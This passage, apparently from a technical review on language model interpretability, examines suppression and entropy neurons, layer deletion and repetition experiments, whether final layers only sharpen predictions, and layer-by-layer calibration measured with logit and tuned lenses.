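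Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons. The probes predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Combinations of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The comparison favours the probes, because their task was a yes-or-no classification, while the model had to choose among all tokens. Still, the result shows that suppression neurons respond to evidence for the tokens they suppress.

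A suppression neuron sharpens the prediction when it lowers the logit of a competing token, and flattens it when it lowers the logit of the leading token. In the logit-lens example with tokens A, B and C, lowering B sharpened the prediction, but lowering A by 0.5 would reduce A's probability from 67 to 55 per cent while leaving it in the lead. If suppression neurons often fire when their own tokens are likely, some of them will flatten predictions, so finding many of them in the last layers isn't enough to show that those layers sharpen.

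### Entropy neurons

Some neurons change the model's confidence while having almost no direct effect on any logit. Gurnee and colleagues found one by looking for neurons with large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them probably does something useful. The neuron they found is in the last layer of a GPT-2 model. It had the 15th-largest weights of any neuron in the model, but its direct effects on the logits varied the least across the vocabulary.

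A neuron in the last layer can't influence any later layer, so the only other way it can affect the output is through the final norm. When the team fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values, the norm's divisor grew sharply and the entropy of the output rose, but the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They called it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between their output weights is −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the entropy.

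#### Writing where the unembedding barely reads

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained this by applying a singular value decomposition to the unembedding. The decomposition ranks perpendicular directions in the residual stream by how strongly the logits respond to each. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the response drops to nearly zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any logit. This surprised the team, because a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 50,257 has enough outputs to use every direction. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these dozen or so directions.

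In the tuned-lens example, a vector of length 5 has a part of length 3 that affects the logits and a part of length 4 that doesn't. Suppose this vector gives "cold" a probability of 73 per cent, as in the four-token example. If an entropy neuron doubles the second part to 8, the vector's length grows to about 8.5, so the norm divides by a larger number and every logit shrinks to 59 per cent of its former value. "Cold" is still the most likely token, but its probability falls to 54 per cent. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction could instead cancel the second part, which would raise the probability of "cold" to 89 per cent.

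In a comparison between a logit-lens reading and the output, entropy neurons therefore act almost entirely through the scale term.

#### The frozen-norm test

To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset and measured how much the model's loss changed. They did this once with the final norm recomputing its divisor, which gives the neuron's total effect, and once with the divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits.

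If we assume that the neuron's average activation in the example is zero, replacing its activation with the average removes everything it added. If the norm then recomputes its divisor, "cold" rises from 54 back to 73 per cent. If the divisor stays at 8.5, "cold" remains at 54 per cent, because the neuron added nothing that the unembedding turns into logits. Replacing a suppression neuron's activation would still have most of its effect with the divisor frozen, because such a neuron works by changing particular logits.

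The team compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The random neurons had about the same effect whether the divisor was frozen or not. For the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. The share of the effect that passes through the norm is

$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

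If the average change in loss is 0.010 with the norm free and 0.002 with it frozen, the share of the effect that passes through the norm is 80 per cent. This split is approximate because both effects are averages of absolute changes. When the two routes change the loss in opposite directions, the direct effect can exceed the total, which makes the share negative.

The share for entropy neurons was around 80 per cent in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only around 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma, where the neurons evidently also have considerable direct effects. Stolfo and colleagues don't know why the models differ. They found that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, produces a larger set of directions that the unembedding ignores, and they suspect this helps entropy neurons form. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most about 7 billion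 parameters.

#### What entropy neurons do on real text

Forcing an activation to a high value shows what a neuron can do, but not whether the model uses it that way. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also studied one of the strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small on ordinary text. They capped the neuron's activation at its average and compared the loss on each token before and after. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right, but prevented very large losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron fired and reduced the loss.

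The team also tested this neuron and other entropy neurons on repeated text. They took 100-token passages and repeated each one, so that the model could predict the second copy with high confidence from the first. During the second copy, they capped each neuron at its average activation from the first. Capping this neuron had the largest effect, reducing the entropy of the output by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence considerably.

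The signal for this comes from induction heads much earlier in the model. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When the team disabled three induction heads in layers 5 and 6, counting from zero, the entropy neuron's activation on the second copy fell close to its level on the first.

On repeated text, a logit-lens reading taken just before the last layer would not include this neuron's contribution and could look overconfident compared with the output. This adjustment makes the prediction less sharp, though it may well improve calibration.

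#### Why a search for suppression misses them

Entropy neurons can lower the model's confidence more than many suppression neurons do, but a search based on skew and kurtosis will usually miss them. It picks out neurons that move a few tokens' logits much more than the rest, and an entropy neuron barely moves any. Skew and kurtosis don't depend on scale, so a neuron could still get a label for tiny effects that happened to be unevenly distributed, even though they are the least important part of what it does.

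Finding entropy neurons requires a different search. Stolfo and colleagues looked for last-layer neurons with large output weights and unusually small variance in their normalised effects on the logits. They also measured how much of each neuron's output weights lies in the directions that the unembedding responds to least, using the bottom 12 directions for GPT-2 Small and the bottom 40, about 1 per cent of the total, for LLaMA 2 7B. In both models, neurons with a large share of their weights in those directions had the largest effects through the norm. The frozen-norm test can then confirm each candidate.

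The search for small sets of tokens also works poorly for token frequency neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues describe in the same paper. These raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, so their effects spread over the whole vocabulary. One of these neurons in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron lowers the model's confidence, as entropy neurons do, but by changing the logits directly.

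### Where the labels go wrong

The product of a neuron's output weights and the unembedding captures only the neuron's direct effect on the output. In the last layer, it omits the neuron's effect on the final norm. A neuron in a middle layer also changes the input of every later attention head and MLP, and these indirect effects can be larger than the direct one or opposite to it. The format of the residual stream also changes with depth, so the unembedding may decode such a neuron's output weights incorrectly. Labels for neurons near the middle layers, where prediction neurons first appear, are therefore less reliable than labels for neurons in the last layers.

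A count also gives the same weight to a neuron that fires strongly on every tenth token and one that almost never fires. Two neurons with opposite effects on the same tokens count as one prediction neuron and one suppression neuron, even if they always fire together and cancel each other out.

The labels have a more basic problem in gated MLPs, which many newer models use, including the Llama and Qwen families. In GPT-2, Pythia and the early Phi models, the activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron that fires strongly always pushes in the direction of its output weights. The activation of a gated neuron is a product of two factors,

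$$a = g(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual vector and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The second factor can be strongly negative. If the first is 2 and the second is −1.5, the activation is −3. A neuron whose output weights lower the logit of "cold" by 1 per unit of activation then raises it by 3.

The sign of the skew is arbitrary in a gated MLP. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged for every input, but turns a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, and nothing in training favours either sign. About half of the high-kurtosis neurons in a layer should therefore count as suppression neurons, whatever the layer does.

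This limits what we can conclude from the published counts. Lad and colleagues report that suppression neurons overtake prediction neurons across 16 models from five families. They discuss the counts for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, where the signs are meaningful, and add plots for Qwen in an appendix. But the five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models among the 16 have gated MLPs, where the signs aren't meaningful. A large excess of neurons labelled as suppression neurons in those models would be hard to explain, and it wouldn't be evidence of suppression. The combined count of prediction and suppression neurons still shows where neurons with concentrated effects on the vocabulary are. We can therefore learn from the location of these neurons in looped models built from Llama, but not from how they split between promotion and suppression.

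The remedy is to run the model on text and multiply each neuron's output weights by its activation before computing the skew. Reversing the signs of both the weights and the activation doesn't change this product, and neurons that rarely fire contribute little to an average over many tokens.

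## Testing whether the last layers only sharpen

Counting suppression neurons shows where they are, but not what the last layers do to a prediction. Lad and colleagues also altered whole layers while models were running and measured how the output changed. They used these results and the neuron counts to form a hypothesis about all of a model's layers.

The hypothesis divides the model's layers into four stages. In the first, detokenization, early layers join tokens into words and names, and their attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. In the second, feature engineering, layers build features of the context, such as its sentiment, that later layers can use. In the third, prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the model, many components each contribute a little to turning these features into candidates for the next token. The last stage is residual sharpening. Lad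 and colleagues caution that the stages overlap, and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

The fourth stage is the least precisely defined. Lad and colleagues suggest that late suppression neurons may delete features the model no longer needs, lower the probability of tokens that can't come next, or calibrate the final confidence, which can mean lowering it. The 2025 conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the stage "residual calibration". The new name covers late layers that flatten a prediction as well as ones that sharpen it, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

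### Three late updates with the same entropy

Suppose a lens gives tokens A, B and C logits of 2, 1 and 0 just before the last layers, so the distribution over them has an entropy of 1.2 bits. Here are three things the last layers might do next.

| What the last layers do | Output logits | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy in bits | KL divergence of the reading from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
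| Multiply every logit by 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Lower B by 1.3 | 2, −0.3, 0 | 0.81, 0.08, 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Raise C by 3.7 | 2, 1, 3.7 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.9 | 2.08 |

The first row shows rescaling, the second shows suppression of a rival, and the third shows a new answer. All three lower the entropy by the same amount, so you can't distinguish them on a plot of entropy by layer. You can identify the new answer by its KL divergence here, but only because C rose from last place to a large lead. If two tokens were nearly tied, a tiny change could swap their order and leave the KL divergence close to zero.

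### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted a layer by setting everything it adds to the residual stream to zero, so that the vector passes through unchanged. They swapped two neighbouring layers by running the second before the first. They did this for every layer and every neighbouring pair, on a million tokens from the Pile. For each altered model, they measured the KL divergence between its output and the original's, the share of positions where the top token stayed the same, and the change in entropy.

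The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original top predictions without any further training, and models with more layers were more robust. That range can't cover every layer, because deleting the first one was catastrophic. It left the models with very flat predictions, perhaps because the first layer works as an extension of the token embedding. Deleting middle layers did little damage and swapping them did even less, which suggests that their order isn't very important. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout and its layers are smaller.

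The last layer was the other weak point. Deleting it is the same as taking a logit-lens reading just before it, since the final norm and unembedding then act directly on $h_{L-1}$. The damage is therefore the gap between that reading and the full model's output. The last layer may cause this gap by sharpening the prediction, supplying a constant that the unembedding depends on, or changing the format of the vector. Replacing the layer's output with its average instead of zero would rule out the constant as a cause. Lad and colleagues used zeros to keep deletion comparable with swapping.

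Deleting an earlier layer is a different experiment, because it can change what the later layers compute. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. Suppose layer 20 raises a token's logit by 2, and layer 21 lowers it by 1.5 in response. Deleting layer 20 removes both changes, so the logit falls by only 0.5 and layer 20 looks almost unnecessary.

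Suppression neurons may contribute to this. Gurnee and colleagues connect them to earlier observations that late MLP layers lower the leading token's logit, which contributes to self-repair. If deleting an earlier layer lowers that token's logit, a suppression neuron has less to suppress, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. No later layer can compensate for the loss of the last one. Some of the extra damage from deleting the last layer could therefore come from its position rather than from a special function.

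#### What a swap measures

Write $h$ for the vector that enters the last two layers, and $F$ and $G$ for what the second-to-last and last layers add. In their normal order, they produce

$$h + F(h) + G\big(h + F(h)\big),$$

and after a swap they produce

$$h + G(h) + F\big(h + G(h)\big).$$

If neither layer's output depended on the other's, both orders would give $h + F(h) + G(h)$ and the swap would change nothing. A swap therefore measures how much two layers interact, but it doesn't show whether they rescale, suppress or supply an answer.

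Swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models caused nearly as much damage as altering the first layer, and again flattened the predictions. GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The residual vector shrinks in the last two layers of some EleutherAI models, which may explain the flatness. If those layers can cancel a large component only in their normal order, swapping them would leave the vector too long, and the final norm would then divide every logit by too much. However, rescaling alone would leave the order of the tokens nearly intact. Recording the length of the final vector and the rank of the original top token after each swap would test this explanation.

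Lad and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the outputs of components in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL before and after a swap. In the second half of both models, an MLP moved to a neighbouring position still wrote in much the same direction, nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. These MLPs looked specialised, each adding something different, whereas neighbouring outputs should resemble each other if each late layer repeated the same correction more precisely. Earlier in the models, an MLP moved one position forward wrote something similar to the layer it had replaced, as iterative inference would predict.

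### Separating the last layer from those before it

Many researchers have removed layers to make models smaller. Lad and colleagues cite work on BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, where removing the final layers preserved most of the performance. They also cite studies of newer models in which removing or compressing deep layers sometimes improved performance. A model can still do well on a task after its output distribution changes a lot, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the damage from deleting the last layer. On a multiple-choice question, a model whose probability for the right option falls from 90 to 40 per cent still answers correctly as long as every other option stays below 40.

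Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, deleted layers one at a time from a 48-layer Mamba model. Mamba carries information between positions with a recurrent memory instead of a transformer's attention, but its layers still add to a residual stream. The model had to supply the missing name at the end of short texts. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give a necklace to the third friend, so the next token should be "Lucas". The intact model put 83 per cent of the probability it assigned to four candidate names on the right one.

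Only the first layer and layer 39, counting from zero, stood out as indispensable. Layer 39 is about four-fifths of the way up, followed by eight more layers, none of which mattered as much for the task. In another experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeatedly removed the layer whose removal reduced accuracy the least, and found that they could remove about half the layers with little loss of accuracy. They saw the same robustness in the transformer GPT-2 Small.

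These results fit the claim that the answer is in place before the last layers, at least when it is a name that already appears in the prompt. They aren't strong evidence that the remaining layers sharpen the prediction. Doubling every logit doesn't change accuracy, so removing a layer that only does this would affect accuracy no more than removing a layer that does nothing. To separate the last layer's effect from those of its neighbours, an experiment would have to remove each layer on its own and record the whole output distribution, preferably replacing the removed layer's output with its average rather than with zeros.

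### Entropy by depth

Lad and colleagues computed the entropy of the logit-lens reading after every layer. They link the change in confidence in the late layers to the rise in suppression neurons and to the growing size of what the MLPs add. On this interpretation, the last MLPs make a large contribution, much of it is suppression, and the prediction sharpens as a result.

But any two quantities that change with depth will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Residual sharpening covers roughly the last tenth of the layers, which is two or three layers in a 24-layer model. In those layers, prediction neurons become less common, MLP outputs grow, and the format of the vector may change, so the correlation can't show which of these changes lowers the entropy. In models with gated MLPs, even the number of suppression neurons isn't very informative.

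The size of the MLP outputs doesn't show whether the last layers only sharpen, either. A large addition could raise the leading token, replace it, or flatten the prediction by lying in directions that the unembedding ignores. Attention outputs generally become smaller relative to MLP outputs with depth, but in GPT-2 models they grow again in the final layer. Lad and colleagues suspect that this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Attention can bring in information from other positions, so GPT-2's last layer could do more than adjust an existing prediction.

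Entropy doesn't always fall in the last layers, either. The 2024 version of the paper reports that it rises there in some Pythia models. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the model toning down overconfident predictions, and note that suppression neurons can do this by making the leading token less likely. Joshi and colleagues also found that confidence changes in the upper layers after the decision has settled. These findings are evidence that the last layers adjust confidence, but in those Pythia models the adjustment flattens the prediction instead of sharpening it.

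Lad and colleagues trained probes for "-ing" on equal numbers of examples with and without that ending, each after 24 tokens of context. Probing doesn't alter the model, so these probes don't show how a neuron affects the prediction.

### Running late layers twice

In the repetition experiment, Lad and colleagues copied a block of consecutive layers and ran it a second time before the rest of the model. The block had three layers in one version and five in another. They plotted the entropy of the output against the depth at which the block began. Repeating later blocks lowered the entropy, as one would expect if those layers sharpen whatever prediction they receive.

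However, repeating almost any block that pushes towards particular tokens can lower the entropy, because the block then pushes twice. As an example, we ignore the final norm and take the reading before a block to be (2, 1, 0) again. One block sharpens the prediction by adding (1, 0.5, 0) to the logits, while another supplies a new answer by adding 3 to C's logit.

| Block | Logits after one pass | Entropy in bits | Logits after two passes | Entropy in bits |
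|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpens | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.90 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.64 |
| Supplies a new answer | 2, 1, 3 | 1.20 | 2, 1, 6 | 0.19 |

The block with the new answer produces the larger fall, so we can't use the fall to identify a sharpening block. Later blocks also contain the MLPs with the largest outputs. Repeating a later block may therefore add more to the residual stream than repeating an earlier one, and have a bigger effect for that reason alone.

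As a control to separate amplification from a real second step, one could save the vector the block added on its first run and add it again instead of rerunning the block. If this lowered the entropy as much as rerunning the block did, the second run would only have amplified the first. A larger drop from rerunning the block would mean that the block was responding to the prediction it received.

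The looped models that Blayney and colleagues studied give some reason for caution. They were trained to repeat layers, yet their entropy didn't fall meaningfully from one loop to the next. An ordinary model has no such training, so a block that receives its own output is processing a kind of vector it seldom or never received during training, and a more confident prediction could be a malfunction. It would help to know whether the top token stayed the same and whether it was correct as often as before.

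### Removing the suppression neurons alone

The most direct test would be to remove suppression neurons from the last few layers and leave everything else in place. One would replace each neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, and do the same to randomly chosen neurons in the same layers with outputs of similar size. Several results are possible:

- If the neurons mainly hold down rivals, removing them would let the rivals' logits rise while the leader's barely changed. The output would become less confident, with the same top token in most cases.
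- Removing neurons that mainly restrain an overconfident leader would raise the leader's logit and make the output more confident.
- Some neurons may decide which token wins, for example by removing an echo of the input. Without them, a token that they had suppressed would return to the top.

One would also have to run the test with the final norm frozen, as in the experiments on entropy neurons, to exclude the neurons' effect on the length of the residual vector. One version of the test should also freeze the other late layers, which might otherwise compensate for the missing neurons and make them look less important than they are.

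Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The nearest results come from removing entropy neurons. When Baroni and colleagues removed the three strongest from GPT-2 Medium, output entropy fell by more than 3 per cent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 per cent. The neurons had therefore been making the model less confident. Removing the same neurons from a version of the model without LayerNorm hardly affected the loss, as one would expect if they work through LayerNorm.

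In a broader comparison, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of final-layer neurons with their averages on 4,000 tokens and measured how much the entropy and the top prediction changed. The entropy neurons changed the model's confidence but had very little effect on which token it ranked first.

These experiments show that some neurons in the last layer rescale a prediction without replacing it. In GPT-2 Medium, these neurons flatten the output on average, so the experiments aren't evidence of sharpening. When Baroni and colleagues removed the three neurons, the model's entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but a gap of about 2 per cent in loss remained. They conclude that the greater confidence of models without LayerNorm has more complex causes than losing these neurons.

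### The case that later layers revise the answer

"Residual sharpening" would be a misleading description if a model's top prediction often changed in the late layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models form an initial prediction and then revise it heavily. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and sorted each layer's top token by its frequency in Wikipedia.

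In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top tokens came from the ten most common in the corpus. Only about a third of the final predictions did. The team then counted how often a layer's top token differs from the model's final one, which they call the decision flip rate:

| Top token in the first layer | Share replaced by the last layer |
|---|---|
| One of the 10 most common tokens | About 80% |
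| Ranked 101st to 1,000th | About 100% |
| Ranked below 1,000th | About 100% |

Across models, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of top tokens at early layers differed from the final top token. This flip rate falls with depth, so a layer near the end is much more likely to have the same top token as the output.

The first layer's flip rate of 80 per cent is better than a constant guess would achieve. The token "the" makes up 4 to 5 per cent of the corpus. If it were the model's final choice about that often, a lens that always predicted "the" would have a flip rate of around 95 per cent.

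#### Revision near the end

Most of this revision doesn't contradict residual sharpening, which is a claim about the last few layers. Under both accounts, the top token should change often in early layers and less often later on. Gupta and colleagues say they focus on what happens before the top token settles. They also cite earlier work which found that the top token often settles before the last layer, and that the second- and third-ranked tokens then settle in order. In that work, later layers kept adjusting the top token's lead and its competitors, which is close to what Lad and colleagues mean by sharpening.

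Their results on facts are more relevant to the last layers. They asked questions with answers of one to three tokens and recorded how early each token of a correct answer reached a high rank. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer reached a high rank at around layer 27 on average. The second did so at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12, presumably because the earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict, as "New" and "York" do for "City". Layer 27 is about 84 per cent of the way through the model, near the depth where Lad and colleagues found the most prediction neurons. Since 27 is an average, some first tokens probably reached a high rank later, in the layers that are supposed only to sharpen.

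The evidence from multiple-choice questions is more mixed. The valid options, such as A to D, moved to the top of the readings in the first half of the model, and then their order changed repeatedly. When Pythia 6.9B had to classify reviews as positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. A switch to "negative" at that point would change the answer, but it would be weaker evidence against residual sharpening than new content would be, because "negative" was already one of the top two candidates.

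The team checked this pattern without a lens. They took the residual vector from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. So the vector determines the set of possible answers well before the end, but the experiment doesn't show when the model computes which one to give. The lens predicted the layer of the switch well in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B it predicted the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, ranked near the top.

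#### Did the tuned lens create the pattern?

A trained lens might favour common tokens simply because they dominate its training. Gupta and colleagues offer several replies, the first being that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the model's output does, so it doesn't favour common tokens overall. But an ideal tuned lens would pass this check at every layer, even a layer whose vectors contained no information about the context.

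They also argue that a biased training method would affect all layers, since every layer's map is trained on the same objective, whereas the excess of common tokens appears only in early layers. This argument isn't decisive either, because the excess would fade with depth even if the training objective caused it. An early vector determines less of the output, so the lens averages over more possible continuations, and common tokens tend to get the most probability in such an average.

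Their strongest check was to retrain the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that the lens received about as many updates for "the" as for a much less common token. "The" remained the second most common top token in the early readings of Pythia 6.9B, far ahead of other tokens with a similar number of updates. If frequent updates had produced the pattern, "the" should have largely disappeared from those readings.

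This makes it unlikely that lopsided training alone produced the pattern, though the check covered only one token. The check doesn't settle whether the model is guessing. When the vector carries little information about the next token, the lens often gives "the", just as a person who knew only the last word of a sentence would often bet on "the" as the next. The early readings therefore show that the vector doesn't yet determine the answer, but not that the model holds "the" as a provisional answer and later replaces it. With the logit lens the pattern reverses, and tokens ranked below 1,000th dominate the early layers. The team attributes this to the difficulty of decoding early vectors with the logit lens, and to the tens of thousands of tokens in that group.

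The dispute matters less near the last layer, where the logit lens's average probabilities are close to the output's. The choice of lens still affects how to interpret a late change in the top token. The tuned lens can account for some late suppression in advance, so if its top token changes in the last layers, either new information has arrived from other positions or the late layers have done something an affine map can't reproduce. A change in the logit lens's top token might instead come from the vector's format. A change that appears with both lenses is therefore better evidence of a new answer than one that appears with only one lens.

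### What each test can distinguish

The table gives the result to expect from each test if the last layers did only one of the three things.

| Test | Rescaling | Suppression of rivals | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the last layer | Same top token, different confidence | Same top token, usually less confidence | Different top token |
| Plot entropy by depth | Rises or falls | Usually falls | Rises or falls |
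| Repeat a late block | Entropy rises or falls | Entropy usually falls | Entropy can fall sharply |
| Remove entropy neurons | Different confidence, same order | Little change | Little change |
| Remove suppression neurons | Little change | Rivals regain probability | A suppressed token may return to the top |
| Count changes of top token by depth | None | None | Some |

The table leaves out swapping layers, measuring MLP outputs and probing neurons because none of the three possibilities predicts a particular result for them. Output entropy can't distinguish between the possibilities either, whether plotted by depth or measured after repeating a block.

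A change of top token can reveal a new answer, but counting these changes doesn't distinguish small shifts in probability from large ones. If token A leads token B by 31 per cent to 30 and the last layers reverse their order, that counts as one change, and so does raising a token from 0.01 per cent to first place. Recording the new top token's earlier rank and probability would separate the two cases, and only the second is strong evidence that the last layers supplied the answer.

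## Measuring calibration layer by layer

Entropy plots and layer-deletion experiments can show that the last layers change a model's confidence, but to tell whether the change is an improvement, we have to compare the model's predictions with the correct answers. Several studies have therefore computed the expected calibration error (ECE) at every layer. They disagree about which layers are best calibrated, partly because they measured different things.

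### The procedure

Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions, because each has one right answer that the model can give as a single letter. The researcher runs the model on each question and saves the residual vector at the last token of the prompt after every layer. At each layer, a lens turns the vector into probabilities, and the researcher records the top answer, its probability and whether it is right. The researcher then sorts each layer's records into bins by probability and computes the layer's ECE from the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. Some studies also report the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest of these gaps. A reliability diagram for each layer shows whether its readings are overconfident or underconfident.

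The results might look like this for an invented 32-layer model, with layers numbered from 0, that is overconfident in every bin:

| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 26 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 28 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

ECE equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction, and is larger when some bins err in the opposite direction. Layers 22 and 26 have the same ECE although layer 26 is much more accurate, so an ECE curve is hard to interpret without an accuracy curve beside it.

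### Choices that change the result

Suppose a middle layer gives the letter A 4 per cent, B, C and D 2 per cent each, and an ordinary word 30 per cent. If we consider the whole vocabulary, the layer's answer is the word, which is wrong, and its confidence is 30 per cent. If we consider only the four letters, its answer is A, with a confidence of 40 per cent after rescaling.

Joshi and colleagues define confidence over the whole vocabulary in one part of their paper and over the answer letters in another. Early layers in their results score about 25 per cent on four-option questions, which suggests that predictions were restricted to the letters. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* tests whether models can tell real news articles from fake ones, and mainly uses the whole vocabulary. Measured that way, accuracy is near zero until about layer 22 of 32. The choice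 can also matter at the last layer, where Mistral 7B's ECE on one of the study's datasets was 0.048 with the whole vocabulary and 0.101 with the letters alone.

Both of these studies score each layer's own answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the probability each layer gives the model's final answer with whether that answer is right. Zhou and colleagues chose this method because users see only the final answer and want to know how far to trust it. The two methods give very different results in early layers. For example, a layer that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent has an ECE near zero when scored on its own answers, but an ECE of 0.35 by Zhou and colleagues' method if the model's final answer is right 60 per cent of the time.

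The number of bins matters most in small datasets. With few examples in a bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and every such difference adds to ECE. The smallest fake-news dataset has 90 test articles. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its predictions evenly over the five bins between 50 and 100 per cent, each bin would hold 18 articles and the expected ECE would be about 0.07. Mistral's reported ECE on that dataset is 0.075, so it could be well calibrated there. The number of bins matters less in larger datasets. When Zhou and colleagues recomputed ECE for LLaMA 3 on non-English questions with 10 to 25 bins, it stayed between 22.8 and 23.3 per cent.

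The choice of lens affects even the accuracy curve. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each layer's top token was the correct next token in a 12-layer model. At layer 7, counting from zero, the logit lens was right 17.0 per cent of the time and the tuned lens 24.6 per cent. They agreed only at the last layer, where both were right 39.0 per cent of the time. Calibration can also depend on the type of classifier used. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained several types on the layers of a forecasting model to predict whether its forecasts would prove correct. One type was persistently overconfident, while another was far better calibrated and equally good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

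*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) uses "calibrated" in a different sense. It plots "calibrated accuracy" by layer, which is accuracy corrected for a model's preference for certain labels and gives no information about ECE. In a true-or-false task, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median probability over the dataset.

### The confidence correction phase

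Joshi and colleagues applied the logit lens to four 32-layer models. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, which they split into four groups of about 3,000 to 4,700 questions each. In Phi-2, accuracy starts to rise at layer 22 and levels off by about layer 26. Expected calibration error rises after layer 25, peaks near layer 28 and falls until the last layer, 31. They call this fall a confidence correction phase, in which the model becomes less overconfident after its accuracy has levelled off.

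The other models have a similar peak:

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy settles | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Accuracy settles at different depths, from layer 17 to layer 27, but ECE always peaks at layer 27 or 28. In Llama 3, the peak comes 11 layers after accuracy settles. The overconfidence therefore seems to depend on how close a layer is to the output rather than on how recently accuracy settled. Late components could produce this pattern, but so could a lens that decodes vectors incorrectly as their format changes near the end.

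The phase was less clear outside MMLU. On four other datasets, which covered grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), Phi-2's accuracy kept improving through the late layers, so a fall in ECE could come from better answers as well as from better-calibrated confidence. On TruthfulQA, Phi-2 was mostly underconfident. Llama 3 showed the phase only on the cause-and-effect questions and did little better than chance on the grammar task.

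#### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls the correction. They took what each of the last three layers of Phi-2 adds, scaled each addition to length one, and averaged them:

$$\hat c = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(c_{29} + c_{30} + c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{h_i - h_{i-1}}{\lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert}.$$

Adding a small positive multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream in the upper layers lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. (An appendix describes the method differently, with linear probes finding the direction.) The same procedure on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B produced directions that didn't consistently improve calibration, although all three models have the correction phase.

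The Phi-2 result is weaker evidence for a dedicated calibration mechanism than it appears. Adding $\hat c$ at layer 28 supplies part of what the last three layers would have added, so it should move the reading towards the output, which is better calibrated. Any added vector can also reduce overconfidence by making the residual vector longer. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a residual vector of length 10, for example, gives a length of 11.2, and normalisation then shrinks every existing logit to 89 per cent of its value. Joshi and colleagues do not report adding random vectors of the same length as a control.

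#### The truncated unembedding

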